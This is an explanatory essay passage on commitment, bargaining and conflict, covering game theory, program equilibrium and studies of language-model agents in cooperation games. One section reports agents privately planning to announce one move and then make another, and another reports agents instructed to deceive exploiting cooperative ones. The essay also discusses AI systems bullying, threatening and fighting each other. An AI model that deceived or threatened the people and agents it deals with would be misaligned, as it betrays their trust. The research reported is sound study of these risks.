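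The theory predicts that a longer future makes conflict more likely. Suppose the resource is worth 100 per round, the lottery costs each player 20, and the responder's chance of winning is 80% now and 20% from the next round on. In the last column, the proposer gives the responder the whole resource this round, but in later rounds gives only what the lottery would then be worth to the responder.

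| Chance of another round | Lottery now is worth | Best credible offer is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 101 |
| 50% | 140 | 110 |

When the future is short, the proposer can offer the responder enough to prevent a fight, but when it is longer, the responder has more to lose from being weak later and prefers to fight now.

Tingley found the predicted effect, especially once participants had some experience with the game. This is good evidence that people respond to the incentive when they face it repeatedly and know the numbers. It is weaker evidence about governments, which rarely know the odds of a war or how fast those odds will change, and which can usually do more than accept or reject a single offer.

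The finding runs against the usual advice, which is that people cooperate more when they expect to meet again.

### What can replace an enforcer?

The usual advice comes from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose that after each round another follows with probability δ, and that both players cooperate until one defects, after which both defect for good. A player who defects gains 1 immediately, by getting 4 instead of 3, but loses 2 in every later round, by getting 1 instead of 3. There are δ/(1 − δ) later rounds on average, so the expected loss is 2δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is therefore stable if this loss is at least 1, that is, if δ is at least 1/3.

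Cooperation through repetition relies on neither player knowing which round is the last. If they knew, both would defect in that round, so they would have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before it, and so on back to the start. It also relies on both players staying able to punish each other, an ability that a declining state in Tingley's game expects to lose.

*CoopEval*, a 2026 study of AI agents by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compares repetition with three other arrangements. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they work as follows:

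- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round but can see what a new partner has done before. A player who defects on one partner can expect later ones to defect in return. It can help to see whom the partner was facing at the time, since defecting on a cheat is different from defecting on someone honest.
- **A mediator.** Each player may hand its move to a third party whose rule is public: cooperate if both players delegate, and defect if only one does. A player whose partner delegates gets 3 by delegating too and at most 1 by refusing.
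- **A contract.** The players agree that anyone who defects pays the other 2. Defecting against a cooperator now yields 4 − 2 = 2, less than the 3 from cooperating. Cooperating against a defector yields 0 + 2 = 2, more than the 1 from mutual defection. Cooperation is then the better move whatever the other player does.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that if some outcome is better for everyone than an equilibrium of the original game, each of these arrangements has an equilibrium that produces that outcome. For repetition and reputation, the chance of another round has to be high enough. But everyone defecting remains an equilibrium, so the arrangements make cooperation possible but don't guarantee it.

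Repetition and reputation require only memory and honest records. A contract requires someone who can collect the payment, and a mediator depends on everyone's trust, so both partly assume an outside enforcer, which states lack. Two companies can use a contract because courts can enforce it.

### Programs that read each other

Computer programs may be able to make binding promises without a court if each can read the other. Howard introduced this idea in 1988 and Tennenholtz developed it formally in 2004, according to *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011). Each player submits a program, which receives the text of the other player's program as input and then chooses a move. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, so neither player can gain by submitting a different one.

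A very short program is enough for cooperation in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma:

```
if other_program == this_program:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

Suppose a program cooperates if the other player's program has the same text and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate and each gets 3. If only one player submits it, it defects and the other player gets at most 1. The promise to cooperate is credible because players can't change what their programs do after submitting them.

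Tennenholtz proved that the players can reach any achievable pair of average payoffs in a program equilibrium, as long as each gets at least what it could guarantee itself, which is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Economists call this kind of result a folk theorem.

In their list of causes, Clifton and colleagues use the 2010 commitment folk theorem of Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Lehrer and Samet, which reaches a similar conclusion for conditional commitments in general. These commitments could be laws or contracts as well as programs, and each player is free to make none and play the original game. One difficulty the four researchers had to solve was circularity. If each player promises only to do whatever the other does, the two promises don't settle what either will do.

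Conditional commitments can help the players but harm everyone else. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of shops that promise to match any competitor's price. These promises remove the shops' reason to undercut each other and can make the monopoly price the best choice for every shop.

The matching program is as fragile as DiGiovanni and Clifton's basic devices, because an extra space in one player's text makes both programs defect. Researchers have found two ways to avoid this problem.

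One approach is to look for a proof. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) describes DupocBot, a program that defects unless it can prove, within a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. When two DupocBots meet, each seems to need a proof about the other's proof, and so on without end. Critch and co-authors nevertheless proved in 2022 that the two cooperate if the limit on proof length is high enough. No opponent can exploit DupocBot, because it cooperates only when it has proved that the opponent will too.

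The other approach is to simulate the opponent, as DiGiovanni and Clifton's disclosure programs do. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise copies what the opponent does against it. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. If the probability is 1%, two such programs run through about a hundred nested simulations on average before one cooperates outright, and then every program in the chain copies that move. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that such programs have the advantage of treating two opponents the same if the two act the same.

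Real agents will often know only part of each other's code. In simulations of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Duclaux and colleagues found that agents could sustain more cooperation when they could see more of each other.

Readable code alone would not have saved the deal between A and B, because B could show A a program that pays 50 tomorrow and then replace it once B is stronger. The program helps only if B cannot change it in the meantime and B's army will obey it.

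### Do language models keep promises that nothing enforces?

Language-model agents often break their announced plans when nothing binds them to those plans. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games, each for ten rounds. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the group, heard the others' announcements and then chose its actual move. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, with 20 runs for each of 126 combinations of game and group.

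How often a model broke its word depended heavily on the game. These are results from groups in which all five agents used the same model:

| Model | Broke its announcement less often | Broke its announcement more often |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort) | 96.7% (diners split a bill) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (lowest effort) | 61.9% (someone has to volunteer) |
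| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (a shared fishery) | 98.6% (a bar that is fun only when it isn't crowded) |

In the games where agents broke their word most often, over 90% of the breaches matched a private plan to announce one move and make another. The plan is text the model generated, so it may not show what led to the choice.

An agent can break its announcement without betraying the others. In the dinner game, five diners split the bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive dish. Each gets a payoff of 3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. The GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and got 2. The Llama agents broke their word just as often, but they announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, and got 2.99 on average.

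Some agents did worse in mixed groups. A single Llama agent that announced first among four Claude agents averaged 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. Shi and colleagues think Llama treated the others' announcements as promises, while Claude and GPT-5.2 treated them as non-binding. Llama did slightly worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else. The losses were much smaller in the other games, where going along with an announcement gives money less directly to agents who break theirs.

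Claude and GPT-5.2 soon became honest with each other in the dinner game, but they did not cooperate. In the first round, about 90% of their announcements were false. By the fourth, they truthfully announced that they would order the expensive dish, and each still received a payoff of 2. Honesty alone does not solve a commitment problem, because the players still have an incentive to defect.

### Four substitutes for an enforcer, tested on language models

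*CoopEval* tested whether repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts help. Tewolde and colleagues told each agent to maximise its own points in four games:

- the Prisoner's Dilemma
- a three-player game about paying into a shared pool
- a trust game, in which one player invests and the other can keep the returns
- the Traveler's Dilemma, in which each player names a price and the lower one earns a bonus at the other's expense

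The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. The repeated games had an 80% chance of another round, which is well above what cooperation requires in theory. The agents proposed their own designs for mediators and contracts and voted on which to use.

On the scale below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to whichever models earn the most.

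| Arrangement | Average over all match-ups | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners included | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

When no arrangement was in place, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly all the time, whether or not it reasoned step by step. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games, and other models exploited it. It also did badly with mediators because it often failed to delegate to them.

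The last column suggests, encouragingly, that selecting for selfish success need not destroy cooperation. Switching to the best earners eliminated what little cooperation there was when there was no arrangement, but with repetition, a mediator or a contract, the same switching drove out the models that kept defecting. However, the simulation only changes how common each of the six models is, so it can't show what would happen if developers trained new models to exploit the arrangement.

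Reputation was the weakest mechanism, although in theory it can work as well as the other mechanisms. Agents cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. They also cooperated more when another round was less likely, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. The agents had trouble using a long record, and in 58% of their explanations under reputation, they mentioned uncertainty about what the other players intended.

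Contracts did best in a setting that suited them, where the software collected every payment automatically and at no cost, and nobody could dispute what had happened. Tewolde and colleagues also ran each combination only three times, so their averages are more reliable than the result for any single pairing.

### Can language models use each other's code?

To use program equilibrium, an agent has to understand what another agent's program will do. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave language models 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and class names that hinted at the strategy, and 84% of the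 time when they replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. Even at 88% accuracy, an agent would misread about one program in eight, so it would sometimes trust a program that defects or punish one that cooperates.

The researchers then had the model Kimi K2 write programs that played ten matches against each other, and allowed rewrites between matches. They gave each agent one of three goals: maximise its own payoff, maximise it without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or maximise it using deception where that helped. Deceptive agents exploited the cooperative ones to some extent but did not do much better than their opponents overall.

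Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated which type of agent would spread if successful types became more common. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable. In the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can take coins that make the other player lose points, the plain payoff maximisers replaced both types.

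Much of this cooperation may not have come from reading code. The programs examined their opponent's code most in the first match, before any rewriting, and much less afterwards, when they relied more on the opponent's past moves. Each match in the Prisoner's Dilemma also lasted ten rounds, so strategies like tit for tat could sustain cooperation without access to code. A stricter test would have agents write programs for a single round, where defecting is the only equilibrium unless the programs can read each other's code.

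## How can the ability to make binding commitments cause conflict?

In the wars Powell models, both sides would be better off if B could bind itself to keep a promise. But a side that can bind itself to keep a deal can usually also bind itself to refuse one. If A and B each commit to taking at least 70% of a prize, they can't reach a deal, even if neither has secrets and both would keep their word.

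### Winning by tying one's own hands

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants to get it for $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe him if he just says that $16,000 is his limit. So he makes a legally binding $5,000 bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. A seller who would rather accept $16,000 than lose the sale has to accept it, and the buyer never has to pay the $5,000.

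Schelling concluded that a bargainer can gain power over an opponent by giving up some of its own freedom. Union leaders may do this by persuading their members that anything below $2 an hour is unacceptable, since the leaders could then lose their positions if they settled for less. A government can do it by negotiating under a law that its legislature won't have time to change.

As in Chicken, the commitment has to be visible and hard to reverse. Even the bet might be reversed, because the third party gets nothing if there is no sale and the seller could offer him a small sum to cancel it.

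Schelling then imagines a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. Whoever first makes an offer with these words wins, because the other side can only accept or refuse. But suppose the two sides bargain by letter, and an offer becomes binding when it is signed. The buyer may sign a letter offering $16,000 while the seller's letter demanding $19,000 is already in the post. Both are then bound to incompatible prices, and there is no sale. Schelling adds that a bargainer who is known to be unable to receive letters may have an advantage, since the other side's commitment can't deter him from making his own.

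### The Nash demand game

The crossing letters resemble a game that Nash published in 1953. Two players each write down a demand for part of 100 without seeing the other's. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each player gets what it asked for. Otherwise, both get 0.

Demands of 70 and 30 are an equilibrium. The player who asks for 30 would get 0 by asking for more, and less than 30 by asking for less. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) note in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* that any two demands that exactly use up the prize are an equilibrium, so 50 and 50 is one, and so is 99 and 1. Both players demanding all 100 is also an equilibrium, since neither could get anything by asking for less while the other demands everything.

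Nash narrowed this down by making the players slightly unsure how much there is to divide. Raising a demand by 1 then adds the same small risk of failure whichever player does it, but the player with the larger demand has more to lose. So if the demands are unequal, at least one player wants to change its own. When the uncertainty is small and both players are risk-neutral, they can expect to reach a deal in equilibrium only if each asks for about 50.

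Schelling was concerned with a different uncertainty, about what the other player will do. A player who might face a demand of 70 can't count on a deal by asking for 50.

### Commit or stay flexible?

A smaller game shows how much players can lose from this uncertainty. Two players divide 100, and each either commits to demanding 70 or stays flexible, without seeing the other's choice. Two flexible players agree on 50 each. A flexible player who meets a committed one accepts the remaining 30.

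| | Player 2 flexible | Player 2 commits |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 flexible** | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
| **Player 1 commits** | 70, 30 | 0, 0 |

This is a game of Chicken, with committing in place of driving straight. It has two pure equilibria, in which one player commits and the other yields. To find the mixed one, let *p* be the probability that the other player commits:

- Committing pays 70 × (1 − *p*) = 70 − 70*p*.
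- Staying flexible pays 30 × *p* + 50 × (1 − *p*) = 50 − 20*p*.

Committing and not committing give the same expected payoff when *p* = 0.4. The probability that both players commit is then 0.4 × 0.4, so bargaining fails 16% of the time. Each player gets 42 on average, 8 less than if neither could commit.

The same calculation works for other demands. If a committed player demands *d*, each commits with probability (*d* − 50)/50:

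| Demand of a committed player | Chance that each commits | Chance of failure | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| 70 | 40% | 16% | 42 |
| 90 | 80% | 64% | 18 |

Larger demands make both players in this game less careful, because winning gets them more and yielding leaves them with less, whereas a worse crash makes both drivers more careful in the mixed equilibrium of Chicken.

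The players' beliefs may not match this equilibrium. Suppose each player thinks the other has a 0.3 chance of committing. Each then expects 49 from committing and 44 from staying flexible, so both commit and get 0. If each had thought the chance was 0.5, they would have expected 35 from committing and 40 from staying flexible, so both would have stayed flexible and shared the prize equally.

### Commitments that might not hold

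In this game a commitment always holds, but real negotiators sometimes back down. In 1982 the economist Vincent Crawford modeled this by giving each player a penalty for backing down, the size of which only that player knows. According to Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011), Crawford showed that disagreement can occur, and that every equilibrium carries some risk of it if a large penalty is unlikely. The likely reason is that an ambitious demand is tempting when both players can probably back down with little penalty, even though one might expect this to make agreement easier.

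A 2008 model by the economists Ellingsen and Miettinen has an even more pessimistic result. According to *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, aggressive and incompatible commitment attempts may be unavoidable if players can try to commit only before negotiations start and their attempts may fail.

Suppose an attempt to commit costs 1 and succeeds 80% of the time, and two players split 100 equally if neither commitment succeeds. Moderate commitments are then unstable. If the two players aim for shares that add up to 100, one of them is aiming for 50 or less. That player would get at least as much by staying flexible, and would save the cost of the attempt. But once one player is flexible, the other does best by trying to commit to taking all 100.

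Now suppose you expect the other player to try for everything:

- If you stay flexible, you get 50 in the 20% of cases where the other's attempt fails. That is 10 on average.
- If you also try for everything, you get 100 when only your attempt succeeds (16% of cases) and 50 when both fail (4%). That is 18 on average, or 17 after the cost.

So both players try for everything, and bargaining fails in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases. If attempts always succeeded, there would be two peaceful outcomes, one for each player taking everything while the other yielded, because the yielding player would gain nothing from an attempt. A small chance that the other player's attempt fails gives the yielding player a reason to try, which removes both peaceful outcomes.

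Conflict in these models depends on the uncertainty. Chlaß and Miettinen write that when both sides know what each would lose by backing down and chance plays no part, the outcome is efficient, and commitment typically affects only who gets what.

### Waiting for the other side to give in

Even a small chance that a bargainer is committed to a demand can cause long delays. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, assume that each bargainer has some chance of being a stubborn type, who demands a fixed share and never accepts less. A flexible player can pretend to be stubborn. Revealing flexibility amounts to accepting the other side's demand, so each player holds out, hoping the other will give in first.

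Levin's (2006) lecture notes, also called *Bargaining and Reputation*, give a simplified version of the model that can be used to calculate how long this takes. Suppose both players demand 70 out of 100, one player in ten is truly stubborn, and a deal loses 10% of its value with each month of delay. A player who gives in now gets 30. Waiting another month loses about 3 but gains 40 if the other player gives in during that month. The expected gain equals the loss if each player gives in at a rate of about 7.5% a month.

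Half of these negotiations last longer than four and a half months. After about 31 months, anyone still holding out must be stubborn, and the 1% of negotiations in which both players are stubborn never end. A flexible player can expect no more than the 30 it would get by giving in immediately, even though nine in ten players would have been willing to split the prize.

But a player can do better by asking for less. If player 1 demands 60 and player 2 demands 70, player 2 has more to gain from giving in, and does so at once 44% of the time. If only one player in a million were stubborn, player 2 would give in at once 97% of the time. When players can choose among many demands, this gives both a reason to ask for less. Abreu and Gul prove that delay disappears as stubborn types become rare, and that more patient players then get larger shares. Their conclusion is less pessimistic than Ellingsen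 and Miettinen's in 2008 because a flexible player in Abreu and Gul's model can always give in.

Real commitments that lapse over time have a similar effect. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), both sides begin with incompatible commitments and settle once one commitment lapses. The terms are more equal when commitments lapse faster.

### How people use commitments in the laboratory

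Chlaß and Miettinen had pairs of people divide 12 euros. One player, the proposer, proposed a split while the other, the responder, set the least she would accept. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In some versions, only the responder or both players could first make a binding commitment, which both then saw.

Responders who could commit demanded about half the money, although a selfish responder should have demanded 10 euros, leaving the proposer with the 2 he would get anyway. When both players could commit simultaneously, they also tended to choose an even split. In late rounds they captured almost all the gains from a deal, while players without commitments still often failed to agree.

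So commitments don't have to cause conflict, and people often use them to insist on equality rather than to exploit others. This was an easy case, though, because an even split of 12 euros is obvious and the players had many rounds to learn what others would do.

### Racing to commit first

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, worries that AI systems will rush to commit before they have thought carefully. The argument is about consequentialists, agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences. Kokotajlo calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who is likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards, because they usually give in to credible threats themselves. The first such agent to commit can largely control what the others do.

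An agent moves "first" here if it commits before learning what the others have committed to, regardless of clock time. The agents would all benefit from learning more before they commit, but each can gain by committing a little earlier than the others.

People usually refuse to be bullied because giving in would invite more bullying. Kokotajlo gives several reasons why this habit may protect AI systems less. An AI system could make a lifelong commitment by changing its own code, and other agents may trust such a commitment more than a human promise. Some AI systems may also be hard to retaliate against, and reputation may matter less to them. Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races are a big problem and doesn't claim that disaster is the default.

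The argument is most convincing for a single encounter with very high stakes. When agents expect to deal with each other many times, a reputation for refusing threats is valuable, and committing first is worth less. Committing early also doesn't help if the other agent doesn't learn of the commitment in time.

### When both sides insist on fairness

Agents can also lock themselves into a conflict while trying to be reasonable. Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that modify themselves to punish bullies. One thinks it is bullying to demand more than the Nash solution, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its standard. When they meet years later, they fight an all-out war.

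Binding commitments can cause conflict even when the disagreement is small. In the European Union's tariff negotiation, if the EU commits to rejecting any tariff above the Nash tariff of 0.33 and the other country commits to rejecting any below the Kalai-Smorodinsky tariff of 0.38, both get a payoff of 0. Any tariff between these two would have given each about 0.6.

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges argues that separately developed AI systems could clash in this way. Suppose two systems must choose the same joint plan to get anything. One plan gives them 9 and 3, and the other gives them 5 each. If one system maximizes the total and the other favors equality, the first chooses the 9 and 3 plan and the second chooses the equal one, so both get nothing. Neither system needs an explicit fairness standard. Training could produce an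 agent that rejects unequal offers because rejecting them protected it from exploitation, or because it learned from people who reject them.

Studies of human bargaining give this worry some support. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split and both get nothing if the other rejects it. Torges cites research by Henrich and colleagues in which average offers usually fell between 42% and 48% among Western university students, but ranged from 25% to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies. Most studies also find less cooperation between people from different cultures than within one culture. But Torges considers this weak evidence, because distrust of strangers could explain it just as well.

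Two intelligent systems that discuss which standard to use face another bargaining problem, because each standard favours one of them. Choosing a rule for choosing the standard would raise the same problem again. Torges thinks many systems may be reasonable enough to agree on a standard anyway, but sees no guarantee that training will produce such systems. Human developers may find it easier to agree beforehand, since they don't yet know which standard would favour their own system.

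### DiGiovanni's model of AI bargaining

DiGiovanni (2026), in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, describes how two AI agents, Alice and Bob, might end up with incompatible demands. Each chooses a program to bargain on its behalf, and the program can respond to what it learns about the other's program. For example, Alice's program could demand everything if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually give in, and otherwise accept no less than half. The interaction has three steps:

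1. **Before bargaining**, each agent can commit to a program or to limits on which program it will use. It can also open or close channels through which it would learn about the other's commitments, or spend time thinking and developing new abilities.
2. **At time T**, both agents know for the first time which program each has committed to.
3. **After T**, the programs exchange demands and state what they will do if bargaining fails. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the prize. If the programs lock in incompatible demands, each agent does what its program said it would do, which may mean fighting.

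DiGiovanni's model assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that neither agent has private information about its strength or values, which rules out Fearon's two main causes of war. It doesn't assume that the agents commit at the same time, maximise expected utility or predict each other correctly.

Bob could avoid a clash by looking at Alice's program before choosing his own. But in *Taboo "equilibrium"* (DiGiovanni, 2026), he may refuse to look because Alice can make her demand depend on whether he does. If Bob looks, he probably intends to adapt to what he sees, so Alice can safely ask for more.

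Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 100, and Bob expects Alice's program to demand 70 if he looks at it. Looking guarantees him a deal, but he gets only 30. If he commits to demanding 50 without looking, he gets 50 if her program accepts half and 0 if it doesn't. Not looking is better for him on average if he thinks the chance that her program will accept half is above 60%. If he thinks it is 70%, he expects to get 35 on average by not looking, but he takes a 30% risk of conflict.

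Bob could instead commit, without looking at Alice's program, to a program that lowers its demand whenever the two demands clash. But Alice's program can read his, so she has a reason to make hers demand more from any program that does this.

The agents might also coordinate without communicating. According to some theories of decision-making, if two agents reason the same way, each can treat its own choice as settling what the other will choose. Both would then make a fair demand and expect the other to do the same. DiGiovanni replies that agents can share a theory of decision-making and still model the situation differently or have different evidence.

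These arguments explain how a clash could happen, but DiGiovanni doesn't claim that one is inevitable. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), he wrote that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall. The argument against looking also depends on whether Alice can detect that Bob looked. If Bob could look secretly and choose a program that gave no sign of it, he could match her demand without being punished for looking.

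### Should we expect a Nash equilibrium?

Many economic models assume that rational players will reach a Nash equilibrium. DiGiovanni thinks this is a bad assumption for AI bargaining. The range of possible conditional commitments is huge, so an agent would need to learn a lot about the other agent to respond optimally. But it has a reason not to, because learning about the other agent may lead to an equilibrium that is worse for it.

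Doubts about Nash equilibrium go back to at least 1984, when the economist Pearce, whom DiGiovanni quotes, pointed out that you can't work out an opponent's strategy just by imagining yourself in their position if they have several reasonable choices. Brandenburger and Dekel's work on rationalizability implies the same for Chicken.

DiGiovanni suggests asking instead what each agent would believe about the other and which action would then seem best to it. This also calls for care with explanations like "Bob doesn't want to move second". Bob has a reason to avoid information only if having it would lead to a worse outcome for him. The explanation therefore doesn't imply that he should ignore all of Alice's offers, even a safe Pareto improvement, which would leave neither of them worse off.

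DiGiovanni is right that assuming equilibrium needs a justification here, but without that assumption, the outcome depends on what the players believe about each other. In the game over 100, bargaining is certain to fail if each player puts the other's chance of committing at 0.3, and certain to succeed if each puts it at 0.5. Unless we have some way to tell what AI agents will believe about each other, we can't use the theory to predict whether failure or agreement is more likely.

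The danger of conflict does not depend on this dispute either. Bargaining fails 16% of the time in the mixed equilibrium of the game over 100. Ellingsen and Miettinen derived their 2008 result without assuming equilibrium, by repeatedly ruling out strategies that are worse than some alternative whatever the other player does. Dropping that assumption can also make the prediction more hopeful. For example, people in Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment were less greedy than the theory predicted.

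### Could agents predict each other?

One reply to DiGiovanni is that rational agents will learn to predict each other from past behaviour. A 1993 paper by Kalai and Lehrer supports this by proving that, under certain conditions, players who keep learning in a repeated game end up close to a Nash equilibrium. DiGiovanni answers that Bob's past choices may be a poor guide to what he will do next. Bob may have made them when less was at stake or when laws protected him, and he may have changed his mind about others since.

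This reply is convincing for everyday negotiations, which provide plenty of relevant experience, but much weaker for a first encounter with enormous stakes. Learning to predict others can also backfire, because others have a reason to demand more from an agent they know will predict their behavior and adapt to it.

Others argue that rational agents will reason alike, so each can predict the other by examining its own thinking. DiGiovanni finds it more plausible that rational agents will fall into several clusters, and that only agents in the same cluster will be able to predict each other this way. The argument is strongest for two copies of one AI model, though even they may think differently if one represents a buyer and the other a seller. For the argument to apply to systems from different developers, they would have to bargain in similar ways, and being good at other tasks doesn't ensure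 that.

The most optimistic reply came in an April 2025 forum post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, where ASI means artificial superintelligence. According to the post, agents can think for as long as they like before committing, provided that they don't look at the other's commitment first. An agent that hasn't looked can't be threatened into giving way, and two superintelligent agents should be good at guessing which demands will be compatible.

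The post also proposes a rule to limit the damage if the agents guess slightly wrong. Suppose both demand 51% of a pie. Each destroys the part of the other's share above 49%, plus another half a percentage point of that share for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, so a small overlap causes only a small loss. But the losses grow quickly with the overlap. If both demanded 60%, each would end up with 20%, and if both demanded 70%, nothing would be left.

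Within days, the post's author reported a "potentially fatal flaw". An agent could gain by giving way to opponents who had committed to a high demand without knowing that it would give way. If agents make this exception, opponents can benefit from being stubborn after all. In a 2026 comment on *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, the author still recommended the pie rule but no longer believed the rest of the post.

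The argument that there is no hurry partly addresses Kokotajlo's worry, since an agent that doesn't look has time to think. But two agents that refuse to look are back in a simultaneous game of Chicken, as DiGiovanni had pointed out in 2023. Whether they avoid a crash depends on how well each guesses what the other will do, and the post gives little reason to think they would guess well.

Limiting the damage is a better idea, but it can change how the agents bargain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has proposed that agents with different ideas of fairness make a series of offers, each worse for the agent making it and slightly worse for the other side, until they meet at a deal that is wasteful but better than conflict. DiGiovanni objects that an agent might refuse to take part because the other side would demand more once it no longer feared a serious conflict. For example, in the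 game over 100, if two committed players got 20 each instead of 0, each would commit two-thirds of the time in the mixed equilibrium, and they would clash in 44% of cases instead of 16%. Each player's average payoff would fall from 42 to about 37.

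## Could more capable agents avoid these losses?

Advanced AI systems may become much better than people at proving what they know and binding themselves to agreements. That would remove many of the usual causes of conflict. But agents could still commit to incompatible demands, so researchers have also looked for ways to make such clashes less harmful.

Clifton and colleagues describe how AGIs might earn each other's trust. An AGI could let a rival inspect copies of itself until the rival understood which commitments the AGI had made. Two AGIs could also build a joint successor, an AI system whose goal is to carry out their treaty. In Powell's example of a growing power, B can't credibly promise A 50 tomorrow because B will then prefer to fight. If both sides had handed their armies to a successor bound by the treaty, B could no longer choose to fight, and A would have no reason to attack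 today.

### Why ability may not be enough

Clifton and colleagues doubt that these abilities will arrive in time. Early AGIs may be opaque to each other, and an AGI that stops to build a more transparent successor could fall behind a rival that doesn't. AI systems may also be able to start destructive conflicts well before they can design successors or examine an opponent's inner workings. Until then, they might be no better than people at making promises or revealing secrets.

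Verification may have limits even among more capable agents. A very complex system's willingness to fight could depend on so many details that others can learn it only by running computationally demanding simulations of what the system would do.

Even if perfect credibility would prevent conflict, a partial improvement in credibility could make conflict worse. An agent has more reason to make threats if others believe them, and it may then have to carry out the ones that fail.

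All of this concerns secrets and broken promises, but clashing commitments would remain a problem. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026), DiGiovanni imagines two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done.

### Making a clash less costly

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how a game is played that leaves no player worse off than in the original game, no matter how that game would have gone. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the term in 2022.

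In the game over 100, both players commit 16% of the time and then get 0. Suppose they find a cheaper way to end a clash, which leaves each of them with 20. If they behave as before, each gains 0.16 × 20 = 3.2 on average. But, as with Yudkowsky's proposal, players have a reason to commit more often if a clash costs them less:

| | Chance that each commits | Chance of a clash | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
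| A clash pays 0 | 40% | 16% | 42 |
| A clash pays 20, same behaviour | 40% | 16% | 45.2 |
| A clash pays 20, players adjust | 67% | 44% | 36.7 |

The less harmful clash is therefore a safe improvement only if the players make the same demands they would have made without it. Most work on safe Pareto improvements is about how to ensure this.

Players may fail to agree on a fair split because they have different expectations about what would happen without one. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives the example of a game of Chicken in which each driver expects the other to swerve, so neither sees a coin toss over who swerves as an improvement. Asking the drivers what they expect doesn't help, because each can gain by claiming to expect the outcome it likes best. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*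 (2025) makes a similar point about a choice between Chicken and a sure $5 for each player, where the better option depends on how the players would play Chicken. A safe Pareto improvement avoids this problem because it is better for the players whatever they would have done.

### Changing the payoffs but not the game

One way to keep demands fixed is to change all of a player's payoffs in proportion. If every payoff doubles, or rises by 5, a rational player has no reason to act differently. Sauerberg and Oesterheld use this in a version of Chicken in which player 2 has a third move, conceding, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never choose it, since swerving always pays more. The rest of the game looks like this:

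| Original game | Player 2 dares | Player 2 swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **Player 1 swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

The players agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper instead of driving, and to let the two words decide what happens:

| Token game | Player 2 writes "dare" | Player 2 writes "swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 writes "dare"** | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
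| **Player 1 writes "swerve"** | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, and none is lower than before. The gain comes from the unused move. If player 1 writes "dare" and player 2 writes "swerve", player 2 concedes and player 1 transfers 3 of the 8 to player 2, so player 1 ends up with 5 and player 2 with 3.

The argument assumes that players treat games with the same structure alike. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states this assumption formally. It is reasonable for ideal players, but real players might be bolder in a game on paper than in a car, even when the structure is the same.

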